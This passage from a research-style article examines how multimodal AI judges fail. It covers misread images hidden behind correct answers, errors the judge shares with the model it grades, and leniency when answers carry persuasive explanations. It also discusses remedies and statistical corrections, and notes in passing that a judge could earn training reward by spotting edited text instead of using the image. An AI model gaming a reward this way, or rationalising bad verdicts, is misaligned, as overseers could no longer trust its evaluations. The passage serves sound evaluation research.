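Accuracy also misses some hallucinations in both roles, because a model can misread an image and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) tested models on 150 diagrams from IQ-style tests. Claude Sonnet-3.5 did best, with 41% of its final answers correct. When they read its reasoning by hand, Kanade and Ganu found a visual error in 29.0% of the correct responses and no error of any kind in only 54.8%.

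These percentages represent 18 and 34 of 62 correct responses. With so few responses, the true rate of visual errors could be anywhere from 19% to 41%.

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for a different kind of task. Three annotators read Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning on 50 geometry problems and counted a visual error only if the misread detail was essential to the answer. The researchers repeated the count after the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

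| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct answers | Correct answers with a visual error | Problems with the image read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 of 50 | 11 (37%) | 22 of 50 |
| After training | 38 of 50 | 15 (39%) | 24 of 50 |

The model gained eight correct answers but read only two more images correctly. The rise from 37% to 39% is far too small to mean anything by itself, and for the older Qwen2-VL-7B the share fell slightly, from 4 of 19 correct answers to 5 of 28. The study does show that training on final answers can raise accuracy without much improving how a model reads images. A developer who trains a judge only on correct verdicts runs the same risk.

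Misreading the image still hurts accuracy. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had misread the image in 17 of its 20 wrong answers and in 11 of its 30 correct ones.

Both studies concern models that developers have since replaced, so their percentages don't describe current models. The most comparable 2026 figure is the 8.1% that Roy and colleagues report for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it covers explanations for both good and bad scores, so it can't show whether the problem has shrunk.

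Even with identical eyesight, a judge will usually have more right results that rest on a misreading. Suppose a model misreads the decisive detail with probability m, and is then still right with probability g. If it is always right when it reads the detail correctly, the share of right results that rest on a misreading is

mg / (1 − m + mg).

If m = 30%, the share of correct results with a false explanation is 10% for a question with four options (g = 25%) and 18% for an accept-or-reject verdict (g = 50%). The judge's share can therefore be nearly twice that of the model it grades, even if both misread images equally often. This is another reason to compare their own-error rates over all statements, not just those that accompany correct results.

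### Judges and people

People provide the labels for most tests of judges, so a judge's accuracy usually means how often it agrees with people. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), experts annotated 5,211 pairs of answers. The best judges at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the better answer in 72% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *MJ1* reports 70% to 76% for newer models on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but that benchmark has different tasks, so the similar scores don't show a lack of progress.

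Other people have to take the same test to show how far such a judge falls short of a person. They will score below 100% wherever annotators disagree. In the Japanese safety study by Noe and colleagues, for example, two people agreed at a kappa of only 0.68, so the judges' best result of 0.55 was closer to human reliability than it might seem.

The gap in plain perception was much wider in 2025. Kanade and Ganu's main benchmark uses generated images for tasks such as counting shapes, reading letters and finding objects in a grid. Seven people scored 96.49% on average, and the best model scored 50.05%. Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often, so the images were hard for models by design. The models were also answering questions rather than grading answers. The result shows that people can reliably settle some visual disputes that those models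 could not, but it is weak evidence of how a current judge compares with a person on ordinary photographs.

### Errors that the judge and the judged model share

A judge that hallucinates less than the model it grades can still be a poor check on it if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose both models answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects every answer that differs from its own. The more often the two give the same wrong answer, the fewer errors the judge catches.

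| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement between the models | Errors the judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 66% | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 12 | 10 | 82% | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. As it agrees more with the model it grades, it catches fewer errors, and at perfect agreement it catches none. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answers are correct, unless people have checked the answers on which the two models agree.

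*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this overlap in text tasks by counting how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In the table, that rate rises from 50% to 83% and then 100%. The study found more overlap between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. Using a judge from another developer should therefore help, but a stronger judge's remaining errors may be more like those of other strong models. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models could reasonably choose the same ones.

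Adding judges to a panel helps less than one would expect from their number. According to *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026), Kohli found that a panel of nine text-only judges carried about as much independent information as two.

With images, the extreme case is a model that checks its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested medical vision-language models and found that they often accepted wrong answers. When the same model gave the answers and checked them, its errors in the two roles were substantially linked. It also found that neither an independent source of answers nor better use of the image was enough by itself to make the checks reliable.

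In a similar case, Cai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini both to write the answers and as one of 14 judges. It rejected 17.7% of its own mistakes on the main set, the lowest rate of any judge. The other 13 averaged 44%. Gemini 3 Flash, which accepted correct answers at about the same rate as GPT-5.4 mini, rejected 40.6%.

GPT-5.4 mini did much better with the answers it had made wrong on purpose, rejecting 80% of them, close to the other judges' average of 84%. This would be expected if it misreads an image the same way each time, because it would then accept natural mistakes that match its misreading and reject deliberate ones that contradict it. But the deliberate mistakes were also answers to easier questions, and GPT-5.4 mini was lenient in general. Separating these explanations would require GPT-5.4 mini to judge another model's natural mistakes on the same images.

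The contrast is another reason to report planted and natural errors side by side. Shared misreadings also differ from the inflated scores that judges may give to models in their own family, because a judge can score those models without bias and still misread images in the same ways they do.

A developer can look for shared errors with a few hundred answers that people have labelled:

- Have the judge grade natural mistakes by its own family and by another family on the same images. A lower CRR for its own family suggests shared misreadings, provided that it accepts correct answers from both families equally often.
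- Ask the judge each question directly, as in the test for misreadings, and count how often it makes the same mistake as the judged model. These are the errors that it is least likely to catch.
- Include a random sample of answers that the judge accepted, since the shared errors will be among them.

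## Instructing and training a judge to rely on the image

A developer whose judge accepts false claims about an image can try remedies ranging from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. Most of these remedies make the judge stricter or get it to use details it has already read correctly from the image, but few improve how it reads the image.

### Adding a sentence to the prompt

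Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence instructions on ten of their judges, with a persuasive explanation attached to each answer. The table gives the average rates and, in the last column, the d′ calculated from them, which measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from correct ones.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
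| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 |
| None, and no explanation attached | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 |

Telling the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by a relative 25%, and telling them to answer first raised it by 13%. The two warnings and the summary made almost no difference. No instruction restored the 40.2% the judges reached without an explanation, so removing the explanation is still the better remedy when only the final answer matters.

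The gain from the conservative instruction came mostly from two small models. The rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 21.6 for Gemma 3 4B, but by an average of only 2 points for the other eight judges. It fell by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

Even Gemma 3 12B didn't get better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. It rejected more of the wrong answers (48.5%, up from 25.8%) but also more of the correct ones (24.8%, up from 9.8%), and its d′ stayed at 0.64. If half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers among those it accepted would fall from 45% to 41%, but it would also accept a sixth fewer correct answers. That may be worthwhile for someone filtering a large pool of training data, but it wouldn't be if correct answers were scarce.

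Pointing the judge to part of the image can make it reject fewer wrong answers. On their questions about locating objects, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the candidate answer and told the judge that the box marked the answer's visual evidence. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with an explanation, and 50.3% with both an explanation and the box. The box correctly marked the object the answer named, but when the answer was wrong, this was the wrong object. A developer who wants to direct the judge's attention should therefore choose the region based on the question, not the answer.

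### Offering more than two labels

Another easy change is to let the judge use an intermediate label, between success and failure. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on judges that grade AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. The judge sees the task, the agent's actions and a screenshot of each step, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

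On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 36% of failures when it could choose only success or failure. It caught 47% when it could also choose "partial success", which the researchers counted as failure. It accepted 90% of the successful attempts either way. On OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop programs, adding the third label raised the share of failures caught from 61% to only 63%.

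Results from JUPE, the benchmark by Cai and colleagues, support the same conclusion. Without explanations, six open models accepted 65% of wrong answers when they had to reply 0 or 1, and 59% when they chose among four labels. They also accepted fewer correct answers with four labels (75% instead of 83%), so in this test the extra labels only made them stricter.

### Letting the judge reason for longer

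The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict helps a judge. When Cai and colleagues told the same six models to think step by step, their average rating of wrong answers rose from 55.5 to 61.9 out of 100, and their rating of correct answers rose from 68.5 to 74.6. The gap between the two barely changed. When the models rated on a scale from 0 to 3, the gap shrank from 15.6 to 12.3 points after conversion to the 100-point scale. The answers being graded came without explanations, so the judges' own reasoning made them more lenient.

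Andrade and colleagues found that more reasoning helped some models. With its maximum reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 64% of the agents' failures instead of 55%, while Qwen3-235B improved only from 51% to 53%. One possible reason for the difference from JUPE is that a judge can find a skipped step by thinking through a long record, whereas more thinking may not change how it sees the colour of an apple. Reasoning can also hurt, because a judge may use it to defend a bad verdict. In one case, the judge justified an agent's answer even though nothing in the agent's screenshots supported it.

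Khan and colleagues also found mixed results, as more reasoning helped judges score single answers but generally hurt their pairwise comparisons. A developer should compare reasoning settings on labelled answers before paying for the highest one.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

A judge that can read the image but favours the more informative answer needs something to compare the answers with. Zou and colleagues first tried having the judge write its own answer in a separate call and use it as a reference. This goes further than telling the judge to answer first, which had little chance of working in JUPE because the judges replied with a single letter.

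When people preferred the less informative answer, which was the case the method was meant for, GPT-4o's agreement with them rose from 26.3% to 31.8%. But when they preferred the more informative one, agreement fell from 85.3% to 80.7%, and overall accuracy dropped by 1.4 points. The judge had begun to reject true details that its own answer didn't mention. In one example, it rejected an answer for stating the position of a sign, even though the position was correct.

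BIRCH avoids this by building the reference from the candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is false and removes what the image can't support, with a note explaining why.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, which Zou and colleagues call the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

In one case, an answer called a plane a Boeing 747. The judge changed this to "a commercial airliner" and added that the exact model could not be confirmed. Because the anchor covers every detail in the answers, the judge no longer has to treat an unmentioned detail as false.

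Zou and colleagues tested eight judges before and after BIRCH on two benchmarks, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. Accuracy rose for every judge on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points. The table shows the results on the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

| Judge | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
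|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 85.3% → 90.1% | 26.3% → 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 82.2% → 86.6% | 29.3% → 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 79.9% → 83.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 68.6% → 71.9% | 39.1% → 44.4% |

BIRCH improved both columns, which a stricter cut-off alone would not do. But the judges remained close to chance on the pairs where the less informative answer was better, and GPT-4o still got more than half of them wrong. The test may also slightly overstate the method's benefit. Before the evaluation, Zou and colleagues changed human labels that they considered mistaken, and their published examples are mostly cases where annotators had preferred an answer that misdescribed the image. Such changes favour a method built to reward visual accuracy.

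BIRCH corrects and merges in a single call, so it needs two calls per comparison instead of one. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, the time per comparison rose from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

### Describing success before looking at the attempt

Andrade and colleagues designed a different two-step procedure to address what they call agreement bias, a judge's tendency to approve flawed behaviour. In one task, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The judge approved the agent's work even though it searched for the product, put an item in the basket without comparing prices, and never checked out.

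The remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, calls the judge twice. In the first call, the judge receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people normally accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives this description along with the full record of what the agent did, and gives its verdict. With the description, the judge detected that the agent hadn't compared prices.

The test covered about 1,300 attempts, and scripts determined whether the agent had succeeded by checking the final state of each task. Andrade and colleagues first corrected faults in the VisualWebArena scripts. In the table, CRR refers to failed attempts and IRR to successful ones, and the d′ values are calculated from these rates.

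| Judge | CRR | IRR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% → 65% | 4% → 8% | 1.50 → 1.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 6% → 12% | 1.68 → 1.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% → 54% | 8% → 11% | 1.25 → 1.33 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% → 87% | 14% → 15% | 1.85 → 2.16 |

GPT-4.1 mini improved the most, gaining 25 points in catching failures and 14 in overall accuracy. All four judges became stricter, but d′ also rose, so they became better at telling failure from success. On VisualWebArena, Self-Grounded Verification caught 71% of failures, while an earlier judging prompt with hand-written criteria for each type of task caught 53% with the same model.

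The description and the verdict have to come from separate calls. When Andrade and colleagues asked for both in one response, performance fell because the judge tended to fit its description to what the agent had done.

Better verdicts also led to better feedback. An agent completed 45% of the VisualWebArena tasks on its own, 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge, and 54% with feedback from a judge that used Self-Grounded Verification. Reaching 54% took 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent used alone. The stricter judge sometimes did harm, though only in 0.8% of tasks. In one, the agent had already given an acceptable answer, but the judge demanded a further price comparison and the agent ran out of steps.

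Nobody has shown that the gains carry over to grading answers about photographs. A developer could test this by asking the judge, before it sees the candidate answer, what a correct answer to "What is on the table?" would have to include. The judge might reply that the answer must give every object's number, colour and position. This should help it notice an omission. It would help less in catching a wrong colour in "three red apples", because a list of what to check doesn't include the apples' actual colour.

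### Why a misread image defeats both procedures

BIRCH and Self-Grounded Verification add text to the judge's input, but the text comes from a model with the same weaknesses. Suppose a judge mistakes the three green apples for red ones. In BIRCH's first step, it would "correct" the true answer from green to red and leave the false answer unchanged. The anchor would then be "three red apples", and the judge would prefer the false answer because it matches the anchor.

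Zou and colleagues report a similar failure. One answer correctly gave a figure as 5,200 million, and the other gave it as 5.2 million. The judge copied the wrong figure into the anchor instead of correcting it. In another case, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still chose the more informative answer. How well the correction step worked also depended on the model. When GPT-5 scored correctness, the candidate answers averaged about 3.2, compared with 4.4 for anchors written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 3.7 for those written by the older LLaVA 1.5.

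In an example from Andrade and colleagues, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in a picture, so the judge approved a wrong result. In another, the judge noticed that the agent hadn't submitted a required comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted the red keys in an image and was writing in the wrong place. A description of how people normally do the task can remind the judge to count the keys, but the judge still has to count them correctly.

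In the diagnostic test by Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about one comparison in seven wrong because it misread the image. A procedure that only made the model follow its own reading would not fix these errors. Fixing them requires a model that reads the detail correctly. Andrade and colleagues suggest specialist vision models for tasks such as counting. A less ambitious option is to have a stronger model write the anchor and the cheaper judge make the comparison.

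### Voting and panels

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation, but not errors that the judge makes consistently. Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade each attempt eight times. Majority voting raised the share of failures it caught from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and lowered it from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. Only 48% of the single verdicts they sampled on failed VisualWebArena attempts were right. If a judge is more likely than not to approve a particular failure, taking more votes makes the majority more likely to approve it.

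A panel of different judges can do better, but only if the judges make different mistakes and the voting rule suits their error rates. Suppose nine judges make independent errors, and each rejects 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones, which are JUPE's average rates without explanations.

| Judges and rule | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 42% | 23% |
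| Nine independent judges, majority rejects | 32% | 4% |
| Nine independent judges, at least three reject | 81% | 35% |
| Two independent judges, at least one rejects | 67% | 41% |

The majority vote catches fewer wrong answers than a single judge, because each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject it. Rejecting an answer once three judges reject it works far better with the same votes. When judges are lenient, the developer should therefore use labelled answers to choose how many rejections to require, rather than assume that a majority is the right threshold.

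Independence is the weak assumption. Kohli's panel of nine text-only judges, mentioned earlier, carried about as much independent information as two. A simple model shows how this can happen. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between its errors, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3. A panel like Kohli's would probably perform more like the last row of the table than the row above it, at nine times the cost of one judge.

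Choosing judges from different developers should lower the correlation, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias in every model family they tested, including families unrelated to the agent's. If a budget allows two or three calls per answer, there is better evidence for correcting the answers first than for taking repeated votes from one judge.

### Training a judge on corrupted answers

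A developer who can change a judge's weights can train it to penalise false visual details. Park and colleagues did this with Perception-Judge, which has two versions, based on Flex-Judge-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

Each training example consists of an image, a question and three answers. The best answer comes from MMPR, an existing dataset that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. A language model makes the second answer by changing a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, while keeping the wording fluent and the logic intact. It makes the third by damaging the reasoning as well. An automatic check discards examples in which the change didn't take effect. Park and colleagues used about 3,000 examples. They used a model to add the errors because models are better at writing a subtle visual error on request than at finding one.

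During training, the judge puts the three answers in order. The correct order is the accurate answer, then the one with only a false detail, then the one with both faults. The reward depends on how close the judge comes:

| Judge's order, best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, false detail, both faults | 1 |
| Correct, both faults, false detail | 2/3 |
| False detail, correct, both faults | 2/3 |
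| False detail, both faults, correct | 1/3 |
| Both faults, correct, false detail | 1/3 |
| Both faults, false detail, correct | 0 |

Park and colleagues base this score on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The score equals the share of the three possible pairs that the judge put in the right order, and it is zero if the reply is in the wrong format.

One weakness of the scheme for reducing hallucination is that the judge earns the same reward in the second and third rows. In the third row it preferred a false description to an accurate one, while in the second it only ranked two bad answers in the wrong order. To address this, a developer could give more weight to the pair that tests vision alone.

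The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each example, the judge produces several verdicts, each of which receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. It then makes verdicts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point. If four verdicts earned rewards of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, their adjusted values would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four earned the same reward, the example would not teach the judge which order to prefer.

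On the diagnostic test, which separates misreading the image from following the answer's text, accuracy rose from 76.6% for Flex-Judge to 85.7% after training. Errors made even though the judge had answered correctly when asked directly about the image fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of cases. Errors made after it had answered the direct question wrongly fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. The training seems to have improved the judge's use of what it read in the image more than the reading itself. However, the test uses the same kind of altered answer as the training data, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with such edits.

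### How well the training carries over

The gains are smaller on the general benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which has 14 tasks. Pairwise accuracy without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for the Flex-Judge version and from 66.3% to 69.1% for the Qwen3 version. The Qwen3 version matches LLaVA-Critic, an earlier judge that was trained on about 113,000 examples and scored 68.9%.

For single scores, Park and colleagues report that training raised the Flex-Judge version's average correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.466, which would put it above GPT-4o's 0.439. But the plain average of its 14 published task correlations is only 0.350, up from 0.303 before training. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 0.439, matching the reported figure. It is therefore doubtful that the small judge matches GPT-4o at scoring, although it improved with training by either calculation.

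Rankings improved most for the Qwen3 version, whose average distance from the human order fell 11%, from 0.498 to 0.444. The older GPT-4V was still closer to the human order, at 0.361.

In a further experiment, Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples in three ways to measure how much of the general improvement came from the altered answers.

| Training | Correlation with human scores | Pairwise accuracy, no ties |
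|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% |
| Pairs with altered answers | 0.458 | 64.4% |
| Rankings of three with altered answers | 0.476 | 64.8% |

Ordinary preference data produced about 70% of the full gain on both measures. Switching from ordinary pairs to altered ones added very little, and ranking three answers added somewhat more. These results concern general judging, so they don't show how much of the rise from 76.6% to 85.7% came from the altered answers. A benchmark where many answers differ in style or reasoning could easily hide an improvement in checking visual details.

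The reward also doesn't depend on the judge's explanation. A judge that ranks the answers correctly earns the full reward even if its explanation mentions a napkin that isn't in the image, so a developer who shows explanations to users has to audit them again after training.

A judge could earn the reward without using the image by learning to recognise text that a model has edited. To check for this, a developer can give the trained judge new pairs with the image blanked out. If the judge prefers the accurate answer in 86% of pairs with the image and 55% without it, it relies mainly on the image. If it still does so in 75% of pairs without the image, much of its accuracy comes from the text. Harmless rewordings by the model that planted the errors are also a useful control.

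## Correcting reported scores for the judge's errors

Even a well-trained judge makes mistakes, and they carry over into any score based on its verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepts can therefore differ from the share that are correct. Simple algebra shows how large the difference can be, and reversing the calculation can sometimes recover the true share.

### How errors change a score

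Let a be the judged model's true accuracy. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − IRR and a wrong one with probability 1 − CRR, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − IRR) + (1 − a)(1 − CRR).

The average rates from JUPE, which kept the answers fixed and varied the explanations, can serve as an example. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly.

| What the model submits | CRR | IRR | Calculation | Measured accuracy |
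|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.6 × 0.767 + 0.4 × 0.576 | 69.1% |
| Answers with a chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.6 × 0.883 + 0.4 × 0.714 | 81.5% |

Explaining its answers raises the model's score by about 12 points, although it gets no more of them right. This can reverse a ranking. A model that is right 80% of the time but answers without explanations would score 72.9%, below the 81.5% of the weaker model with explanations. Even a perfect model would score only 76.7% without explaining its answers, and a model that explained its answers could beat that while being right 32% of the time.

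If both models submit bare answers and the judge has the same CRR and IRR for both, their scores stay in the right order but the gap between them shrinks. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by CRR − IRR, so a 20-point lead would appear as 3.8 points. The judge would overrate any model with a true accuracy below about 71% and underrate any model above that.

These rates are only illustrative, because Cai and colleagues filtered the questions and the averages cover very different judges. With the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, the 60% model would score slightly lower when it explains its answers with a chain of thought (66.7%) than when it gives bare answers (69.7%).

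### Working back to the true accuracy

Solving the equation for a gives

a = (measured accuracy − 1 + CRR) / (CRR − IRR).

For the bare answers, this is (0.691 − 0.576) / 0.191, which returns the original 60%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, using sensitivity, which here equals 1 − IRR, and specificity, which equals CRR.

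The researchers also tested the correction on real human preferences. GPT-4.1 mini judged pairs of text answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes to estimate its error rates. For six models, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, extending roughly 9 to 13 points either way.

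*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction, also to text. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items, each pair from different reviewers of the same paper, as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction therefore divides by 0.84, which hardly increases the uncertainty.

### The cost in precision

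JUPE's average rates give a denominator of 0.191 for bare answers and 0.169 for answers with a chain of thought. Dividing by these numbers multiplies sampling error by 5.2 and 5.9, respectively. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a measured accuracy of 69.1% has a margin of error of about ±2.9 points, while the corrected accuracy of 60% has a margin of about ±15 points.

That margin treats CRR and IRR as exactly known. In practice they come from a limited number of human labels, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues include this in the variance:

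variance of a = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × CRR(1 − CRR)/m₀ + a² × IRR(1 − IRR)/m₁] / (CRR − IRR)²

Here p is the measured accuracy, n the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human-labelled sample. With 180 labelled answers, the margin for the average JUPE judge grows to about 38 points, which makes the corrected score too imprecise to be useful. More benchmark questions would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small labelled sample.

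A developer with 180 human labels can also estimate the model's accuracy from those labels alone. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the benchmark, the share that people marked correct is an unbiased estimate, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The correction is more precise than this only if the judge is good enough. When the model is right half the time and the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the formula requires the judge to be right at least 85% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues checked seven judges against their condition. None met it on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier text benchmark.

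A method called prediction-powered inference combines both sources. In the version known as PPI++, the estimate is

share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted on the benchmark − share accepted in the labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. For a poor judge it falls towards zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the basic version, with λ fixed at 1, has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

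The table applies their variance formulas to a model with a true accuracy of 60%, using 1,000 judged answers and 180 human-labelled ones. The second judge is hypothetical, with a CRR of 90% and an IRR of 10%.

| Method | Margin with JUPE's average judge | Margin with the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7.2 points | ±7.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±38 points | ±6.7 points |
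| PPI++ | ±7.0 points | ±4.9 points |

The average JUPE judge's 1,000 verdicts add almost nothing to the human labels under either method. A developer in that position would gain more by spending the budget on more labels or a better judge.

### When the correction holds

The judge must reject wrong answers more often than correct ones, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as an assumption of the method. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the verdicts contain no information about accuracy.

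CRR and IRR must also be the same on the benchmark as in the labelled sample. The main advantage of Rogan and Gladen's method over PPI++ is that the share of correct answers may differ between the benchmark and the sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a benchmark with a true accuracy of 50% and labelled samples with accuracies from 25% to 75%. Their estimate stayed unbiased, but the estimate from prediction-powered inference did not.

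A change in the kind of image or question is a bigger problem because it can change the rates. In JUPE, the judges' average CRR without explanations was 36.5% on medical images and 50.9% on questions that tend to provoke hallucination. Their IRR was 24.8% and 20.1%, respectively. Correcting both scores with the overall averages would make a model with a true accuracy of 60% appear 68% accurate on the medical images and 52% accurate on the other set.

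The judge's error rates must also fit each model being judged. If a developer used the rates for answers without a chain of thought to correct the 81.5% that the model scored with one, the corrected accuracy would be 125%. An impossible value is a useful warning, but a wrong correction often gives a plausible number.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go when a developer compares two models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to text questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly ahead by 4.8 points, but both judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen's. Their CRR − IRR was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

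| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology (true value +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with shared rates made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The 95% intervals for all four estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt which model was ahead. With separate rates, the intervals included zero but were wide, running from about −64 to +53 points with one judge and −64 to +35 with the other. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

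In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the difference between the judge's error rates on their answers was small enough to be chance. Correcting the scores with shared rates still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points. So although it is worth testing whether the rates differ, finding no significant difference doesn't make it safe to share them. Each judged model needs its own labelled answers, at least until a developer has good evidence that the judge treats the models alike.

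### Three judges on the same answers

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of correction. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSHBench, a set of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. Each tested model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Gemini-3-pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max then received this output with the image, the question and the reference answer, and decided whether the output contained a hallucination. The definition of hallucination included faulty reasoning as well as false visual claims.

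The table gives the percentage of outputs that each judge marked as hallucinated, for four of the judged models.

| Judged model | Gemini-3-pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-max | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.6 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 47.7 |
| GeoZero | 64.2 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.9 | 64.2 | 58.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 47.4 |

Liu and colleagues tested eight models without applying their own remedy for hallucination. Among these, LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest hallucination rate when Gemini-3-pro was the judge and the lowest when GPT-5.2 was the judge.

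The choice of judge also changed the measured benefit of having a model zoom in on the relevant part of the image before answering. In a version of the test where the judges also received a close-up of that part, this remedy lowered GeoZero's hallucination rate by 10.8 points when either GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-max was the judge, but by only 2.4 points when Gemini-3-pro was.

To see which judge to believe, Liu and colleagues had people label 100 outputs.

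| Judge | Agreement with the majority vote | Agreement with people | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 81% | 67% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 95% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-max | 93% | 75% | 0.50 |

Each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, which inflates the first column. Liu and colleagues also compared each judge with the other two wherever those two agreed, and the figures fell only slightly, to 79%, 93% and 90%. Qwen3-max looks almost as reliable as GPT-5.2 by either measure, yet people disagreed with a quarter of its verdicts. Agreement among judges was a poor guide to accuracy here, although the exact figures are uncertain with only 100 labels.

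### What a majority vote repairs

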